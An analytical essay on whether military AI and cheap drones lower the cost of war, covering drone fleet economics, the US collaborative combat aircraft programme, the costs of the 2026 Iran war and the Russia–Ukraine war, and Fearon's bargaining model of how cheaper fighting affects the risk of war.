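The Congressional Budget Office also found that the military had lost drones at a considerably higher rate than crewed aircraft. This is partly because commanders make good use of drones by sending them where they would not risk a crew. But the military must buy a replacement for each drone it loses, and a $239 million aircraft is too expensive to treat as expendable.

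These figures do not test the RAND argument about storage, because the drones flew about twice as many hours a year as the crewed aircraft. Keeping a combat drone in a hangar for 20 years could save far more than 17 percent, though no air force has yet kept a fleet of them that way.

An aircraft's size and purpose also seem to affect its hourly cost more than whether it carries a pilot. According to Acquisition Talk, the Predator and Reaper drones and the RC-26, a small crewed propeller aircraft, each cost about $5,000 or less per flying hour. The E-8 JSTARS, a crewed jet with a large ground-scanning radar, cost about $100,000.

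### The crews of uncrewed aircraft

A drone flown by remote control saves very little labour. The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed propeller drone, needs a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one Reaper on watch around the clock takes more than eight people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave and training. The Air Force also needs mechanics, a crew near the runway to handle take-off and landing, and analysts to watch the video. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Hoehn, Sayler and DeVine, 2022) lists personnel and skills among the issues Congress should consider when it funds drones.

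A Reaper stays in the air much longer than a fighter, so it does more work for the number of people it needs. Even so, flying 950 combat drones this way would take 1,900 people at consoles at the same time, and 950 radio links that an enemy could jam.

Most of the personnel saving therefore depends on software that flies the aircraft with little help. If one person commands five drones, 950 need only 190 commanders. But someone directing five aircraft in a missile fight has little time to examine each target, and even less with 20. An air force that wants cheap mass has a financial reason to move people from in the loop to on it, or out of it, however slow its enemy's machines are. (The next section covers how much of a defence budget goes on people.)

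Heitzenrater and colleagues think mission command will survive and AI will not take over command as a whole. Under mission command, senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not, so the main limit is information rather than thinking power. This could keep people in charge of setting objectives while software chooses when to fire.

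### The American programme

The US Air Force has a strong motive to buy cheap aircraft. Its fleet in 2022 was less than half its 1990 size, and its average fighter is about 30 years old, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The Air Force is trying to get more aircraft into a fight at lower cost with collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), semi-autonomous drones that accompany crewed fighters and carry extra missiles or sensors.

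The first two models are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, originally estimated that the service could field more than 100 of the aircraft by 2029 at around $30 million each, roughly a third of the price of an F-35 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force wants to procure first CCA drones in 2027*, 2026). The Air Force awarded both companies the first production contracts in June 2026, and six companies will compete to supply the autonomy software (Scanlon, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026). By October, General Atomics had brought in Boeing-owned Spirit Defense to help it meet rising demand (Trevithick, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up*, 2026).

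The price of the drones is still uncertain. In March 2026 Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the programme, said that it was running below $30 million per aircraft, according to Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026). The Air Force asked for nearly $1 billion to start buying in 2027. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* calculates that this would cover about 40 aircraft if the price drops below $25 million. Analysts cited by Military Times expect roughly 30, or about $33 million each. The money also covers initial spare parts, so the lower estimate doesn't prove Helfrich wrong. The price per drone changes the result in the earlier table, where a fleet of 950 drones is slightly cheaper than the 300 jets at $25 million per drone but $4.5 billion more expensive at $30 million.

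CCAs have not yet reduced Air Force spending either. In the same 2027 request, the service asked for 38 F-35s and 24 F-15EX fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes CCA funding as the biggest single addition to an aircraft procurement budget that would rise by 1.67 percent, to $30.64 billion. The plan is for CCAs to fly with crewed jets, so buying both is consistent with it, but the saving is hypothetical. The Air Force would get more aircraft than it could have had by buying only crewed ones, and would pay more in total.

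The Air Force also plans to buy far fewer CCAs than in the RAND example. It told Congress in April that it would buy more than 150 before fiscal year 2031, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031*. At 30 to 40 a year, buying 950 would take 24 to 32 years.

### How a cheap aircraft becomes expensive

Military aircraft tend to gain features during development, and each addition usually makes sense on its own. The cost of the Global Hawk programme rose 22 percent, from $7.8 billion to $9.5 billion. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed part of this to new radios and satellite terminals, and part to signals-intelligence and radar equipment that cost more than expected. All of this equipment is useful on a surveillance aircraft.

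Adding features to a drone reduces how many a force can buy, which matters most when the force relies on numbers. Suppose planners give a $17 million drone a better radar for $4 million, a secure radio for $3 million and a jammer for $2 million, raising its price to $26 million. A budget of $24 billion then buys about 920 drones instead of about 1,410. Under the square law, each improved drone has to be 2.3 times as lethal as the original to make up for the smaller number, although its price has risen by only about half. Under the linear law, 1.5 times as lethal is enough. Planners who expect duels, or who think their drones will struggle to find the enemy, therefore have a reasonable argument for the better radar.

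A higher price also changes how commanders use the aircraft. Losing a $25 million drone on one sortie in 20 costs an average of $1.25 million per sortie, while losing one on one sortie in five costs an average of $5 million. At the higher loss rate, a commander may hold the drones back, which defeats the purpose of buying aircraft cheap enough to lose.

One alternative is to build simpler aircraft that never return. But earlier RAND research found that reusable drones are much cheaper if a war requires more than a few sorties from each. Expendable ones make sense only if the Pentagon can be sure of using each aircraft just a few times, if losses will stay high for a long time, or if recovering the aircraft is very expensive. A reusable drone needs landing gear and a longer-lasting engine, so it may cost more to buy but less to use.

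Heitzenrater and colleagues warn the Pentagon against fitting every drone with top-end equipment. The Air Force seems to agree in principle. According to Military Times, officials said war games for a Pacific conflict favoured larger numbers of lower-cost CCAs, and nine companies have contracts to work on prototypes for the second batch.

The Pentagon's record is a reason for doubt. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2026 that most major weapon programmes had yet to fully adopt a "minimum viable product", a first version with only the essential features. It had found in 2024 and 2025 that the Pentagon was struggling to carry out earlier reforms meant to speed up delivery.

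Planners who rely on past costs can also be too pessimistic. CSIS's *Updating Augustine’s Law*, which extends a well-known record of how fighter prices have risen over the decades, cites NASA's estimates of what it would cost to develop SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. NASA's cost model predicted nearly $4 billion under the agency's usual methods, more than ten times what SpaceX spent. Even its estimate for a more commercial approach was more than four times the actual cost. A new company that works differently might likewise build a combat drone for much less than the record of fighter prices suggests. But SpaceX could also fly the same rocket design for many customers, while a combat drone has few buyers, and they tend to ask for changes.

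### When the rival also buys in mass

In the RAND example, only one side switches to cheap drones. Suppose an air force replaces its 300 jets with 950 drones at $17 million each and saves nearly $8 billion. Its rival then buys 1,000 drones of the same quality. Under the square law, the rival now wins with 312 aircraft left, even though its fleet is only 5 percent larger. The first air force has to buy more, and after about 460 extra drones it has spent the whole saving. Because a small lead in numbers is always worth having under the square law, the law gives neither side a reason to stop there.

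*Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains this pattern with two ideas from outside military theory. The Red Queen effect, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place, describes rivals who cancel out each other's purchases. Jevons's paradox describes a single buyer who uses more of something because it has become cheaper, and is named after the Victorian economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Either effect would be enough to use up the saving on each aircraft.

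The side with more factories benefits most from a contest in numbers. In 1944 the Allies built over 167,000 aircraft and the Axis just under 68,000, according to War on the Rocks. Under the square law, that 2.5-to-1 advantage could have offset a sixfold disadvantage in lethality. The article's author hoped that uncrewed systems would again give the United States both better technology and greater numbers.

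That hope depends on who can build the most drones. In RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Google and Airbus Defence and Space, argues that a war fought mainly by machines would favour the country that can combine AI with robotics and build the resulting machines by the million, which he thinks is now China. Combat jets are much harder to mass-produce than quadcopters, so China's lead in small drones may not fully extend to them. But if it does, the United States would be moving from a contest over quality, where it has usually been ahead, to one over quantity, where it would have to outspend a rival with more factories.

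## Defence budgets and the total cost of recent wars

Cheaper drones and smaller targeting staffs each reduce one line of a military budget. Whether AI makes war cheaper for a whole country depends on how large those lines are and what the armed forces do with the savings.

World military spending has grown for 11 years in a row. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts it at $2,887 billion in 2025, 2.9 percent more than in 2024 after inflation and 41 percent more than in 2016. American spending fell by 7.5 percent to $954 billion because the United States approved no new aid for Ukraine through the Pentagon's budget that year, not because of AI. SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor. Congress has since approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, according to StratPost's news report *SIPRI*, and the administration wants $1.5 trillion for 2027.

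AI may have lowered the cost of war even though total spending has risen, because budgets might have risen even faster without it. But if AI has saved money, governments have spent the savings on other things.

### What a smaller payroll would save

The Pentagon requested about $850 billion for fiscal 2025, with 21 percent for military personnel, 40 percent for operations and maintenance, 20 percent for procurement, and 17 percent for research and development. Operations and maintenance includes fuel, repairs, training, health care and most civilian wages.

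If personnel take up a quarter of a defence budget and AI lets the armed forces cut their personnel by a tenth, the saving is 2.5 percent of the budget. On a $1 trillion budget, that is $25 billion a year, before paying for the AI. The increase that the administration wants for 2027 is about 20 times as large.

Cutting a tenth of active-duty troops would also be hard. The United States has about 1.3 million, so a tenth is 130,000 people. Replacing the 2,000-person targeting cell of 2003 with a staff of 20, as in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, removes 1,980 people, and it would take about 66 cuts of that size to reach 130,000. For now the Army is growing. In 2026 the administration asked to move $4.3 billion within the budget, mostly to Army personnel and operations. CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026) gives a rising number of soldiers as the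 likely reason.

An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, says that about 650,000 support contractors cost the Pentagon $270 billion a year, a quarter of its budget, for work such as maintaining computers and delivering supplies. Much of that is the office-like work that AI does best, so cutting this bill by a tenth as well would double the saving to about 5 percent of the budget. But the essay proposes that the Pentagon spend at least $40 billion of the money now spent on contractors on AI-driven drones and vessels, so it argues for cheaper warfare but not for a smaller budget. It also claims that uncrewed vessels can deliver strikes at a third of the cost of aircraft carriers. The author got that comparison from four chatbots and admits that it may be wrong.

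### The bill for the war on Iran

Official accounts of the 2026 war, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, include only the Pentagon's extra costs, not the wages and running costs it would have paid in peacetime. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) gives the Pentagon's figures up to 29 June, and CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* gives an independent estimate from the same month.

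| Billions of dollars | Inspector General | CSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | 22.3 | 26.1 |
| Lost and damaged equipment | 3.7 | 1.8–3.5 |
| Deployment and operations | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| Fuel prices and security | not listed separately | 1.5 |
| Damage to bases | not counted | 4.0–9.4 |
| Total | 33.4 | 34–42 |

Munitions make up about two-thirds of both totals. The totals are close partly because two differences cancel out. CSIS adds the cost of damage to bases, but it assumes that active combat raised operating costs by only 10 percent. The Pentagon reports several times as much extra spending on operations.

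The cost of the war kept growing after the April ceasefire. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated it at $38 billion by 1 August, according to a CBO letter quoted in the Econbrowser blog post *CBO on Iran War Costs* (2026). CNA's *Iran war has cost US military US$38 bn* (2026) reports that CBO put the cost of replacing munitions at $21.7 billion. By 13 November the Pentagon's total had reached $48.3 billion, according to ABC News' *Iran war costs surpass $48B as lawmakers demand unreleased estimates* (2026). The increase from CBO's August figure is roughly $3 billion a month, the rate CBO had predicted if the fighting continued at July's intensity. Nearly a third of the total came after June, long after the main bombing campaign had ended.

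Some outside estimates are much higher. In the spring, Stephen Semler, an independent analyst, put the cost at $71.8 billion, which Responsible Statecraft says includes $11.9 billion of lost or damaged assets and American subsidies for Israel's munitions. Much of the gap comes from operations. Semler estimates these at $15.8 billion in Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology*, based on what each ship and air unit costs to run, while CSIS counts only spending beyond what the budget already covered. Semler's approach is a better measure of the resources a war uses, but it overstates how much the Pentagon would have saved without the war.

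The price of a munition is also disputed. Linda Bilmes, a public-finance specialist at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon values the munitions it fired at old prices, while replacements cost two to three times as much. A Tomahawk missile that cost $1 million to $2 million to make now costs $3 million to $6 million under signed contracts. If everything in the Inspector General's $22.3 billion cost two to three times as much to replace, the total would be $45 billion to $67 billion. CSIS also tries to use replacement prices, and its estimate is far lower, so Bilmes's multiple probably doesn't apply to the whole stock.

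Interceptors take the longest to replace. CBO thinks the United States has probably used between half and two-thirds of its missile-defence interceptors since June 2025, and that rebuilding the stock will take at least five years, according to Roll Call's *Iran war has cost $38 billion and counting, CBO says* (2026). A dollar total doesn't measure the risk of having too few interceptors in a war with China.

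Drones account for a large share of the cost of lost equipment. CBS News reported 24 lost MQ-9 Reapers at $30 million or more each, for a total of at least $720 million, or between a fifth and two-fifths of CSIS's estimate for equipment. Losing a Reaper costs less than losing a fighter jet and kills no crew, but commanders risk drones more readily.

In June the administration asked Congress for an extra $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for the Pentagon. CSIS attributes only about a third of the full request to the war. It estimates that $7.6 billion of the $21 billion for munitions would replace what American forces fired in Iran, so other budgets will have to pay for the remaining replacements. CBO attributes more to the war, about $42 billion, or 63 percent of the Pentagon's part.

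None of these figures includes what the war cost everyone else. CSIS expects benefits for American veterans to cost $12 billion over 30 years, and accepts an estimate that the American public paid $40 billion more for fuel. Moody's, a financial research company, puts the total cost to Americans at $132 billion, more than three times what the Pentagon had spent by August. That total excludes the losses of Iran, Israel, Lebanon and the Gulf states.

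### Which of these costs AI could have changed

AI could have pushed most of these items in either direction:

| Item | How AI could have reduced it | How AI could have increased it |
|---|---|---|
| Strike munitions | Fewer weapons for each target | More targets ready to strike |
| Interceptors | Finding Iranian launchers before they fired | More American strikes, and more retaliation |
| Lost equipment | Better routes around air defences | More use of drones in dangerous areas |
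| Operations | Fewer staff and better supply planning | More flights |
| Damage to bases | Fewer Iranian launches | More retaliation |

The best-documented saving from AI is in targeting staff, and it is small compared with the cost of the war. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, a cell of 2,000 people working eight-hour days costs $1.6 million a day, and a cell of 20 costs $16,000. Over the 38 days of the main campaign, the difference is about $60 million. At CSIS's prices, that would buy 600 bombs with guidance kits ($100,000 each) or 23 Tomahawks ($2.6 million each).

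The choice between Tomahawks and bombs had a far larger effect. Both deliver about 1,000 pounds of explosive very precisely, but one Tomahawk costs as much as 26 bombs. American forces fired many long-range missiles in the first days, then switched to bombs once they controlled the air. According to CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*, the war had cost $11.3 billion by day 6 and $16.5 billion by day 12, so the average daily cost fell from $1.9 billion in the first six days to $0.9 billion in the next six. Iran was also launching far fewer missiles and drones by then, which saved interceptors. AI may have helped to destroy Iran's air defences and launchers sooner, but nobody has published evidence of how much.

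### When a cheaper strike costs more

When a lower price leads people to use more of something, they lose part of the expected saving. Economists call this a rebound effect. If people use so much more that total spending rises, the result is Jevons's paradox, which came up in connection with combat drones.

The condition is simple. Let the cost of a strike fall by a factor *f* and the number of strikes grow by a factor *g*. Total spending on strikes is then *g*/*f* times what it was before, so it rises whenever *g* is larger than *f*. The share of the expected saving that disappears is (*g* − 1)/(*f* − 1). In this example, each strike costs a quarter of what it did, so *f* is 4:

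| Growth in strikes | Spending, compared with before | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% |
| Twice as many | 50% | 33% |
| Four times as many | 100% | 100% |
| Six times as many | 150% | 167% |

The cost of a strike has to include everything that grows with the number of strikes, such as weapons, fuel and flying hours. AI software that cuts the cost of planning may therefore barely change the cost of the whole strike. At 340 targets a day, the 2,000-person cell costs about $4,700 per target and the 20-person cell about $47. Adding a $100,000 bomb brings the totals to $104,700 and $100,047. The software cuts staff costs by 99 percent but the cost of the strike by only 4.4 percent, and *f* is 1.047.

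Total spending therefore rises if commanders order just 5 percent more strikes. The threshold is even lower if flying costs are included or the strikes use Tomahawks. If AI makes target lists longer without changing the price of weapons, it will almost certainly raise spending, provided commanders have the aircraft and bombs to strike more of the list.

Guidance for small drones differs because it reduces the number of weapons needed for each hit. For an ordinary Ukrainian pilot with a $50 module, *f* is 4.5, so spending falls unless the number of arrivals grows more than 4.5-fold.

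Limited supply can also prevent a rebound, as a shortage of aircraft and bombs probably did in Iran. Maven could still raise spending in a later war if the Pentagon had stockpiled large numbers of cheap drones by then.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia spent an estimated $190 billion on its military in 2025, or 7.5 percent of its economic output, and Ukraine spent $84.1 billion, or 40 percent of its output. These SIPRI totals cover all military spending, not only spending on the war. Russia's spending rose by 5.9 percent and Ukraine's by 20 percent.

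Russia is a direct test of whether cheap weapons reduce what a country spends on war. SIPRI says Russia has bought large numbers of cheaper systems, especially drones, to limit the cost of operations, and that these partly made up for earlier losses of aircraft and armoured vehicles. Total spending has still risen every year since 2022. It grew more slowly in 2025 than in any other year of the war, so cheaper weapons may have limited the increase somewhat, but sanctions raised procurement costs by forcing Russia to find new suppliers.

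Long-range drones also make up too little of Russia's military spending for their price to change the total much. If Russia launches 350 to 500 a day at $35,000 each, it spends $4.5 billion to $6.4 billion a year on them, or about 3 percent of its military budget. SIPRI also found a new secret category for social policy in Russia's 2025 defence budget, which it links to the war's growing social cost. AI does not reduce payments to soldiers who have already been wounded or to the families of those already killed.

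Drone guidance could save Ukraine an estimated $1.6 billion at most, or 1.9 percent of its military spending. Ukraine was producing 4.5 million drones in 2025, according to the Hoover Institution essay. If all of them were $450 FPV drones without guidance and 15 percent reached their targets, they would cost about $2 billion and 675,000 would arrive. With a $50 guidance module on each drone and a 75 percent success rate, the same number would arrive from 900,000 drones, which would cost $450 million.

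Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it is more likely to fit the module to all 4.5 million drones. It would then spend $225 million more and get five times as many arrivals, and AI would have made its defence more effective for the money without reducing what it spends. (The calculation is generous to AI, since some real drones were long-range models and many pilots did better than 15 percent.)

Most of the cost of the damage falls outside both countries' military budgets. In February 2026 the World Bank, working with Ukraine's government, the European Commission and the United Nations, estimated that reconstruction and recovery would cost almost $588 billion over ten years, about seven times Ukraine's military spending in 2025. Cheaper attack drones save Russia money, but they increase the cost of reconstruction if Russia uses them to hit more power stations. Artillery, bombs and missiles also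 caused much of the destruction, so the estimate cannot be treated as the cost of drone attacks, let alone of AI.

### What the AI itself costs

The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, about 1.4 percent of the total. Most of that was for the drones and vessels themselves, so the figure overstates spending on software. In the fiscal 2027 request, AI infrastructure and the Air Force's first combat drones alone total about $5.2 billion.

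The war became an occasion to request more money. The June request included $5.1 billion for cybersecurity and autonomy, but CSIS links only about $0.5 billion of that to the fighting. It also included $2.4 billion for drones, which CSIS thinks would buy future models rather than replace the lost Reapers.

Software contracts are smaller but growing fast. By May 2025 the Pentagon's contracts with Palantir for Maven had reached about $1.3 billion, up 165 percent in a year, according to Vision of Humanity. If that sum covers five years, the cost is $260 million a year. Removing 1,980 posts at $200,000 each would save more than that, $396 million a year, but only if the posts were full-time and permanent, and the Pentagon doesn't keep a 2,000-person cell for urgent targets in peacetime. If the posts exist only during a war, the saving from a campaign like the one in Iran is the $60 million calculated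 earlier, less than a quarter of one year's cost. This comparison leaves out the other work Maven does for its many other users.

Much of the spending also recurs. Computing costs rise with use, and models need new data when the enemy changes its equipment or camouflage. The companies in the Scarlet Dragon exercises revised their software every 90 days, and each revision needs testing. If 50 people spent a month testing each of four updates a year, at $100 an hour, the labour would cost about $3.2 million, slightly more than the price of one Tomahawk missile. Live trials with aircraft and weapons would cost far more. Cutting tests is still a poor way to save money, because a single error can waste a missile or destroy a school.

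Defending against a rival's cheap drones is another expense. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that protecting 100 sites from small drones would cost about $7.4 billion, plus $500 million a year to operate the defences. Over ten years that is $12.4 billion, or $124 million per site, whether or not anyone attacks. Most of this cost arises because airframes are cheap, but guidance that resists jamming could make some of the defensive equipment obsolete sooner.

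### Did AI save money in Iran?

The best argument that AI lowered the war's cost is that faster targeting may have shortened the expensive opening phase. Ending that phase one day early would have saved about $1 billion, the difference between the average daily costs before and after day 6. Ending it a day and a third early would have saved the full value of the Maven contracts. These daily figures are rough, since CSIS's *$3.7 Billion* had put the first 100 hours at less than $0.9 billion a day, but even half of the $1 billion would be several times what Maven saved in staff costs.

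Better targeting may also have reduced the number of weapons needed. Cooper reported 13,629 strike munitions against more than 13,000 targets, or about one each. Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology, 120-day edition* compares this with 1.65 per target in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2017, and 1.35 in Libya in 2011. At the Iraq and Syria rate, American forces would have needed nearly 8,000 more weapons. Those would have cost $0.8 billion if all were $100,000 bombs, or about $7.3 billion if a third were as expensive as Tomahawks. Semler assumes a mix close to the second.

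Semler doubts the official count. If Cooper meant strikes and not individual munitions, the true number of munitions was closer to 20,000, and nearly all of this saving disappears. The targets also differed from those in Iraq and Syria, and no published evidence links the lower ratio to AI.

One argument against a saving is that computer vision may well have let American forces hit more targets than their staff could otherwise have prepared. Just 600 additional bombs would have used up the saving on staff. The length of the war added a larger cost. Fast targeting didn't produce a settlement, and in November the Pentagon was still paying for operations that began in February.

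On the published figures, the second argument is somewhat stronger for the war as a whole, because the costs it cites appear in the accounts, while the largest savings depend on events that might have happened without AI. But it is far from conclusive, because nobody can observe the same war without AI. Without Maven, the United States might have fought a smaller campaign, a longer one or none at all. Comparisons with Iraq in 2003 don't solve this, because the enemy, the weapons and the aims were all different.

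The Pentagon could use exercises to measure part of AI's effect on the cost of war. It could give two staffs the same targets, let only one use the AI software, and count the hours each staff worked, the weapons it used and the mistakes it made. The results would give a sound figure for the cost of preparing a strike, but they wouldn't show how many more strikes a commander with the software would order in a real war.

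## Whether cheaper fighting makes war more likely

A commander who pays less for each strike may order more of them, and a government that expects to pay less for a war may be readier to start one. *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2019) raises this possibility. But if the rival's costs also fall, the rival becomes readier to resist. The two governments can also still settle without fighting. Whether savings make war more likely depends on who gets them and how much each side knows about the other.

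### Why rivals usually settle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gave political scientists their standard model of the choice between fighting and settling. Fighting is costly, so both sides would do better to agree at the start on the terms the war would eventually produce. Fearon asked what stops them from doing so.

Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 20. A can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from war, and B can expect 40 − 20 = 20. Any split that gives A between 40 and 80 is better than war for both. In general, if *p* is what A wins on average, the range runs from *p* minus A's cost to *p* plus B's cost.

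If both costs halve, the range shrinks to between 50 and 70. Even if war cost nothing, leaders who dislike gambling would still prefer some splits to the risk of losing everything. So when each side knows the other's strength and costs, cheaper fighting changes the terms of the deal without causing a war. If only A's cost falls to zero, for example, A will refuse anything below 60, though it would have accepted 40 before.

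Whether these costs are high depends on the stakes. A $40 billion war is cheap to a government that fears for its survival but far too expensive in a dispute over fishing rights, so the same saving can matter in one conflict and not in another.

A narrower range can rule out a peaceful settlement when only a few compromises are practical. Suppose the border can follow a river, which gives A 45, or a ridge, which gives A 75. If war costs each side 20, both sides prefer either line to war, but if it costs each side 10, each line leaves one side preferring war. They could still avoid war if A got the ridge border and paid B 10. Because such payments, or deals that link several issues, are usually possible, Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars. Powell (2006) goes further and disputes that indivisible prizes eliminate the bargaining range at all.

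### Guessing the other side's cost

War becomes a real possibility once A has to guess B's cost of fighting. Suppose A's cost is 20 and B's is either 10 or 30, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, which B can accept or fight. B will accept a demand of up to 70 if its cost is 10, and up to 90 if its cost is 30.

Demanding 70 is safe. Demanding 90 gains A 20 more if B gives way, but leaves A with 40, a loss of 30, if B fights. With even odds, A does better to demand 70. If fighting cost A nothing, war would be worth 60 to it, and a refusal would leave it only 10 worse off than the safe demand. A would then demand 90 and accept an even chance of war.

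The same comparison works for other changes in cost:

| Change | A's cost | B's possible costs | A's gain if B gives way | A's loss if B fights | A's best demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 or 30 | 20 | 30 | 70, no war |
| A fights for nothing | 0 | 10 or 30 | 20 | 10 | 90, even chance of war |
| All costs halve | 10 | 5 or 15 | 10 | 15 | 65, no war |
| All costs fall by 10 | 10 | 0 or 20 | 20 | 10 | 80, even chance of war |
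| B becomes harder to read | 20 | 5 or 35 | 30 | 25 | 95, even chance of war |

When all costs halve, A's possible gain and possible loss both halve, so its choice stays the same. If only A's costs fall, only its possible loss shrinks. In this model, a saving for only the side making demands is therefore more dangerous than a proportional saving for both sides.

The fourth row is an important exception. If every cost falls by the same *amount*, small costs fall by a larger proportion than large ones, and A starts to gamble. Military savings could be proportional, as when software cuts the number of weapons needed per target, or roughly fixed, as when software replaces a headquarters staff.

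In the last row, B's average cost is still 20, so there is no saving, but A is less certain what that cost is. This is enough to produce the same even chance of war. New weapons that nobody has seen in a major war could easily have this effect, whatever they cost.

B can't solve the problem by telling A its true cost. A high-cost B gets 30 if A believes its cost is low and only 10 otherwise. Both kinds of B would therefore say that their cost is low, and A would learn nothing from the announcement. In July 1914 Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight, and one had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

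### How the risk changes with A's cost

With only two possible costs for B, the risk jumps from zero to a half. In Fearon's model, B's cost can take any value in a range, so the risk changes gradually. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40. If A demands 60 + *t*, B fights whenever its cost is below *t*, which happens with probability *t*/40.

Compared with a safe demand of 60, A gains *t* if B accepts and loses its own war cost *c* if B fights. Its average gain is *t* × (40 − *c* − *t*)/40. Because *t* and 40 − *c* − *t* always add up to 40 − *c*, their product is largest when they are equal, so A's best choice is *t* = (40 − *c*)/2.

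| | A's cost | B's possible cost | A's demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 0 to 40 | 70 | 25% |
| Both sides' costs halve | 10 | 0 to 20 | 65 | 25% |
| Only A's cost halves | 10 | 0 to 40 | 75 | 37.5% |
| A fights for nothing | 0 | 0 to 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Only B's costs halve | 20 | 0 to 20 | 60 | 0% |

Fearon proves more generally that there is always some risk of war if A's own cost is small enough. The table also shows that a saving for the defender makes war less likely, because A expects more resistance and demands less. By this logic, cheap interceptors and drone boats that help a country defend itself should make others more careful about threatening it. But the same country may be the one making demands in its next dispute, and the saving would then make war more likely.

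A change of this size would be hard to detect in the historical record. Across eight crises, raising the risk from 25 to 37.5 percent would increase the expected number of wars from two to three, and luck could easily produce that difference. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. If so, whether a particular crisis leads to war depends partly on chance.

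### Disagreement about who would win

Making war cheaper for both sides is more dangerous when they disagree about who is stronger. Suppose they are fighting over something worth 100, and each believes it has a 65 percent chance of winning. If war costs each side 20, each expects 45 from fighting, so they can divide the 100 in a way that gives both at least that much. If the cost halves for both, each expects 55, and no split can satisfy both.

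If war would cost each government 20, their estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to as much as 140 percent before a deal becomes impossible. If it would cost each of them 10, the limit is 120 percent. When war is cheaper, less overconfidence is therefore enough to rule out a deal.

Fearon's main example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced how good its own forces were.

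Military AI could make this problem worse. Satellite images can show how many aircraft a country has, but not how well their software will work, and a government that proves its software works may help the enemy defeat it. On the other hand, cheap surveillance could reveal more about the enemy's forces. If A knew B's strength and true cost of fighting, it would demand exactly what B would accept, and even a side that could fight at no cost would have no reason to go to war. But surveillance is better at finding launchers than at measuring a government's resolve, so it would probably remove only part of the uncertainty.

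### Fighting before a rival gets stronger

Fearon's other main explanation is that governments can't commit to keeping a deal. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning today, but only 30 percent once B's new drone fleet is ready. B can give A at most 20 now in return for peace. When the drones arrive, the two sides will bargain again, and A can expect a share of about 30. Waiting is therefore worth at most about 50 to A.

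If war costs A 20, fighting today is worth 40 to A, so A waits. If war costs A 5, fighting today is worth 55, so A attacks. B would promise not to use its future strength, but A cannot enforce that promise. A cheaper war is more dangerous here even if both sides save the same proportion, because A compares its own cost of fighting with a loss it expects anyway.

Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power make bargaining break down in this way. The speed of adoption may therefore matter more than the price of the weapons. If a military gets a little better each year, its rival has time to adjust and can be compensated along the way. A military that seems about to leap ahead may provoke an attack before it benefits from its new equipment.

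### Money, casualties and political cost

Fearon's cost includes everything a government dislikes about fighting. To see which part matters, suppose A's cost of 20 consists of 6 for money, 10 for its soldiers' deaths and injuries, and 4 for political trouble at home. In the example where B's cost was 10 or 30, A starts to gamble when its own cost falls below 10.

| | Money | Casualties | Political trouble | Total |
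|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| AI cuts the money by 5 percent | 5.7 | 10 | 4 | 19.7 |
| AI cuts the money by half | 3 | 10 | 4 | 17 |
| Machines replace most soldiers in danger | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The earlier estimate for the Pentagon put the saving from cutting both troops and contractors at about 5 percent, and a saving of that size does not change A's choice. Replacing soldiers with robots takes A past the threshold without saving any money. The split is invented, but it shows how robots could make war more likely without shrinking the defence budget.

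For a rich country, money may already be a weak restraint. The $48.3 billion the Pentagon had spent on the war with Iran by mid-November is less than 0.2 percent of annual American output, so even halving it would have changed little for the country as a whole. Ukraine devotes 40 percent of its output to its military, so halving that cost would matter far more there. But Ukraine is defending itself, and in the model a saving for the defender reduces the risk of war.

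Leaders and their citizens also don't bear these burdens equally. Fearon treats each country as a single actor and leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer, although he thinks such cases are very important in practice. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) addresses this gap. It argues that soldiers' deaths make endless war politically unfeasible for an aggressor, and that wars will become more frequent without those deaths, even if autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would. Because this argument concerns casualties and their political effects, it would apply equally to robots that cost more than the soldiers they replaced.

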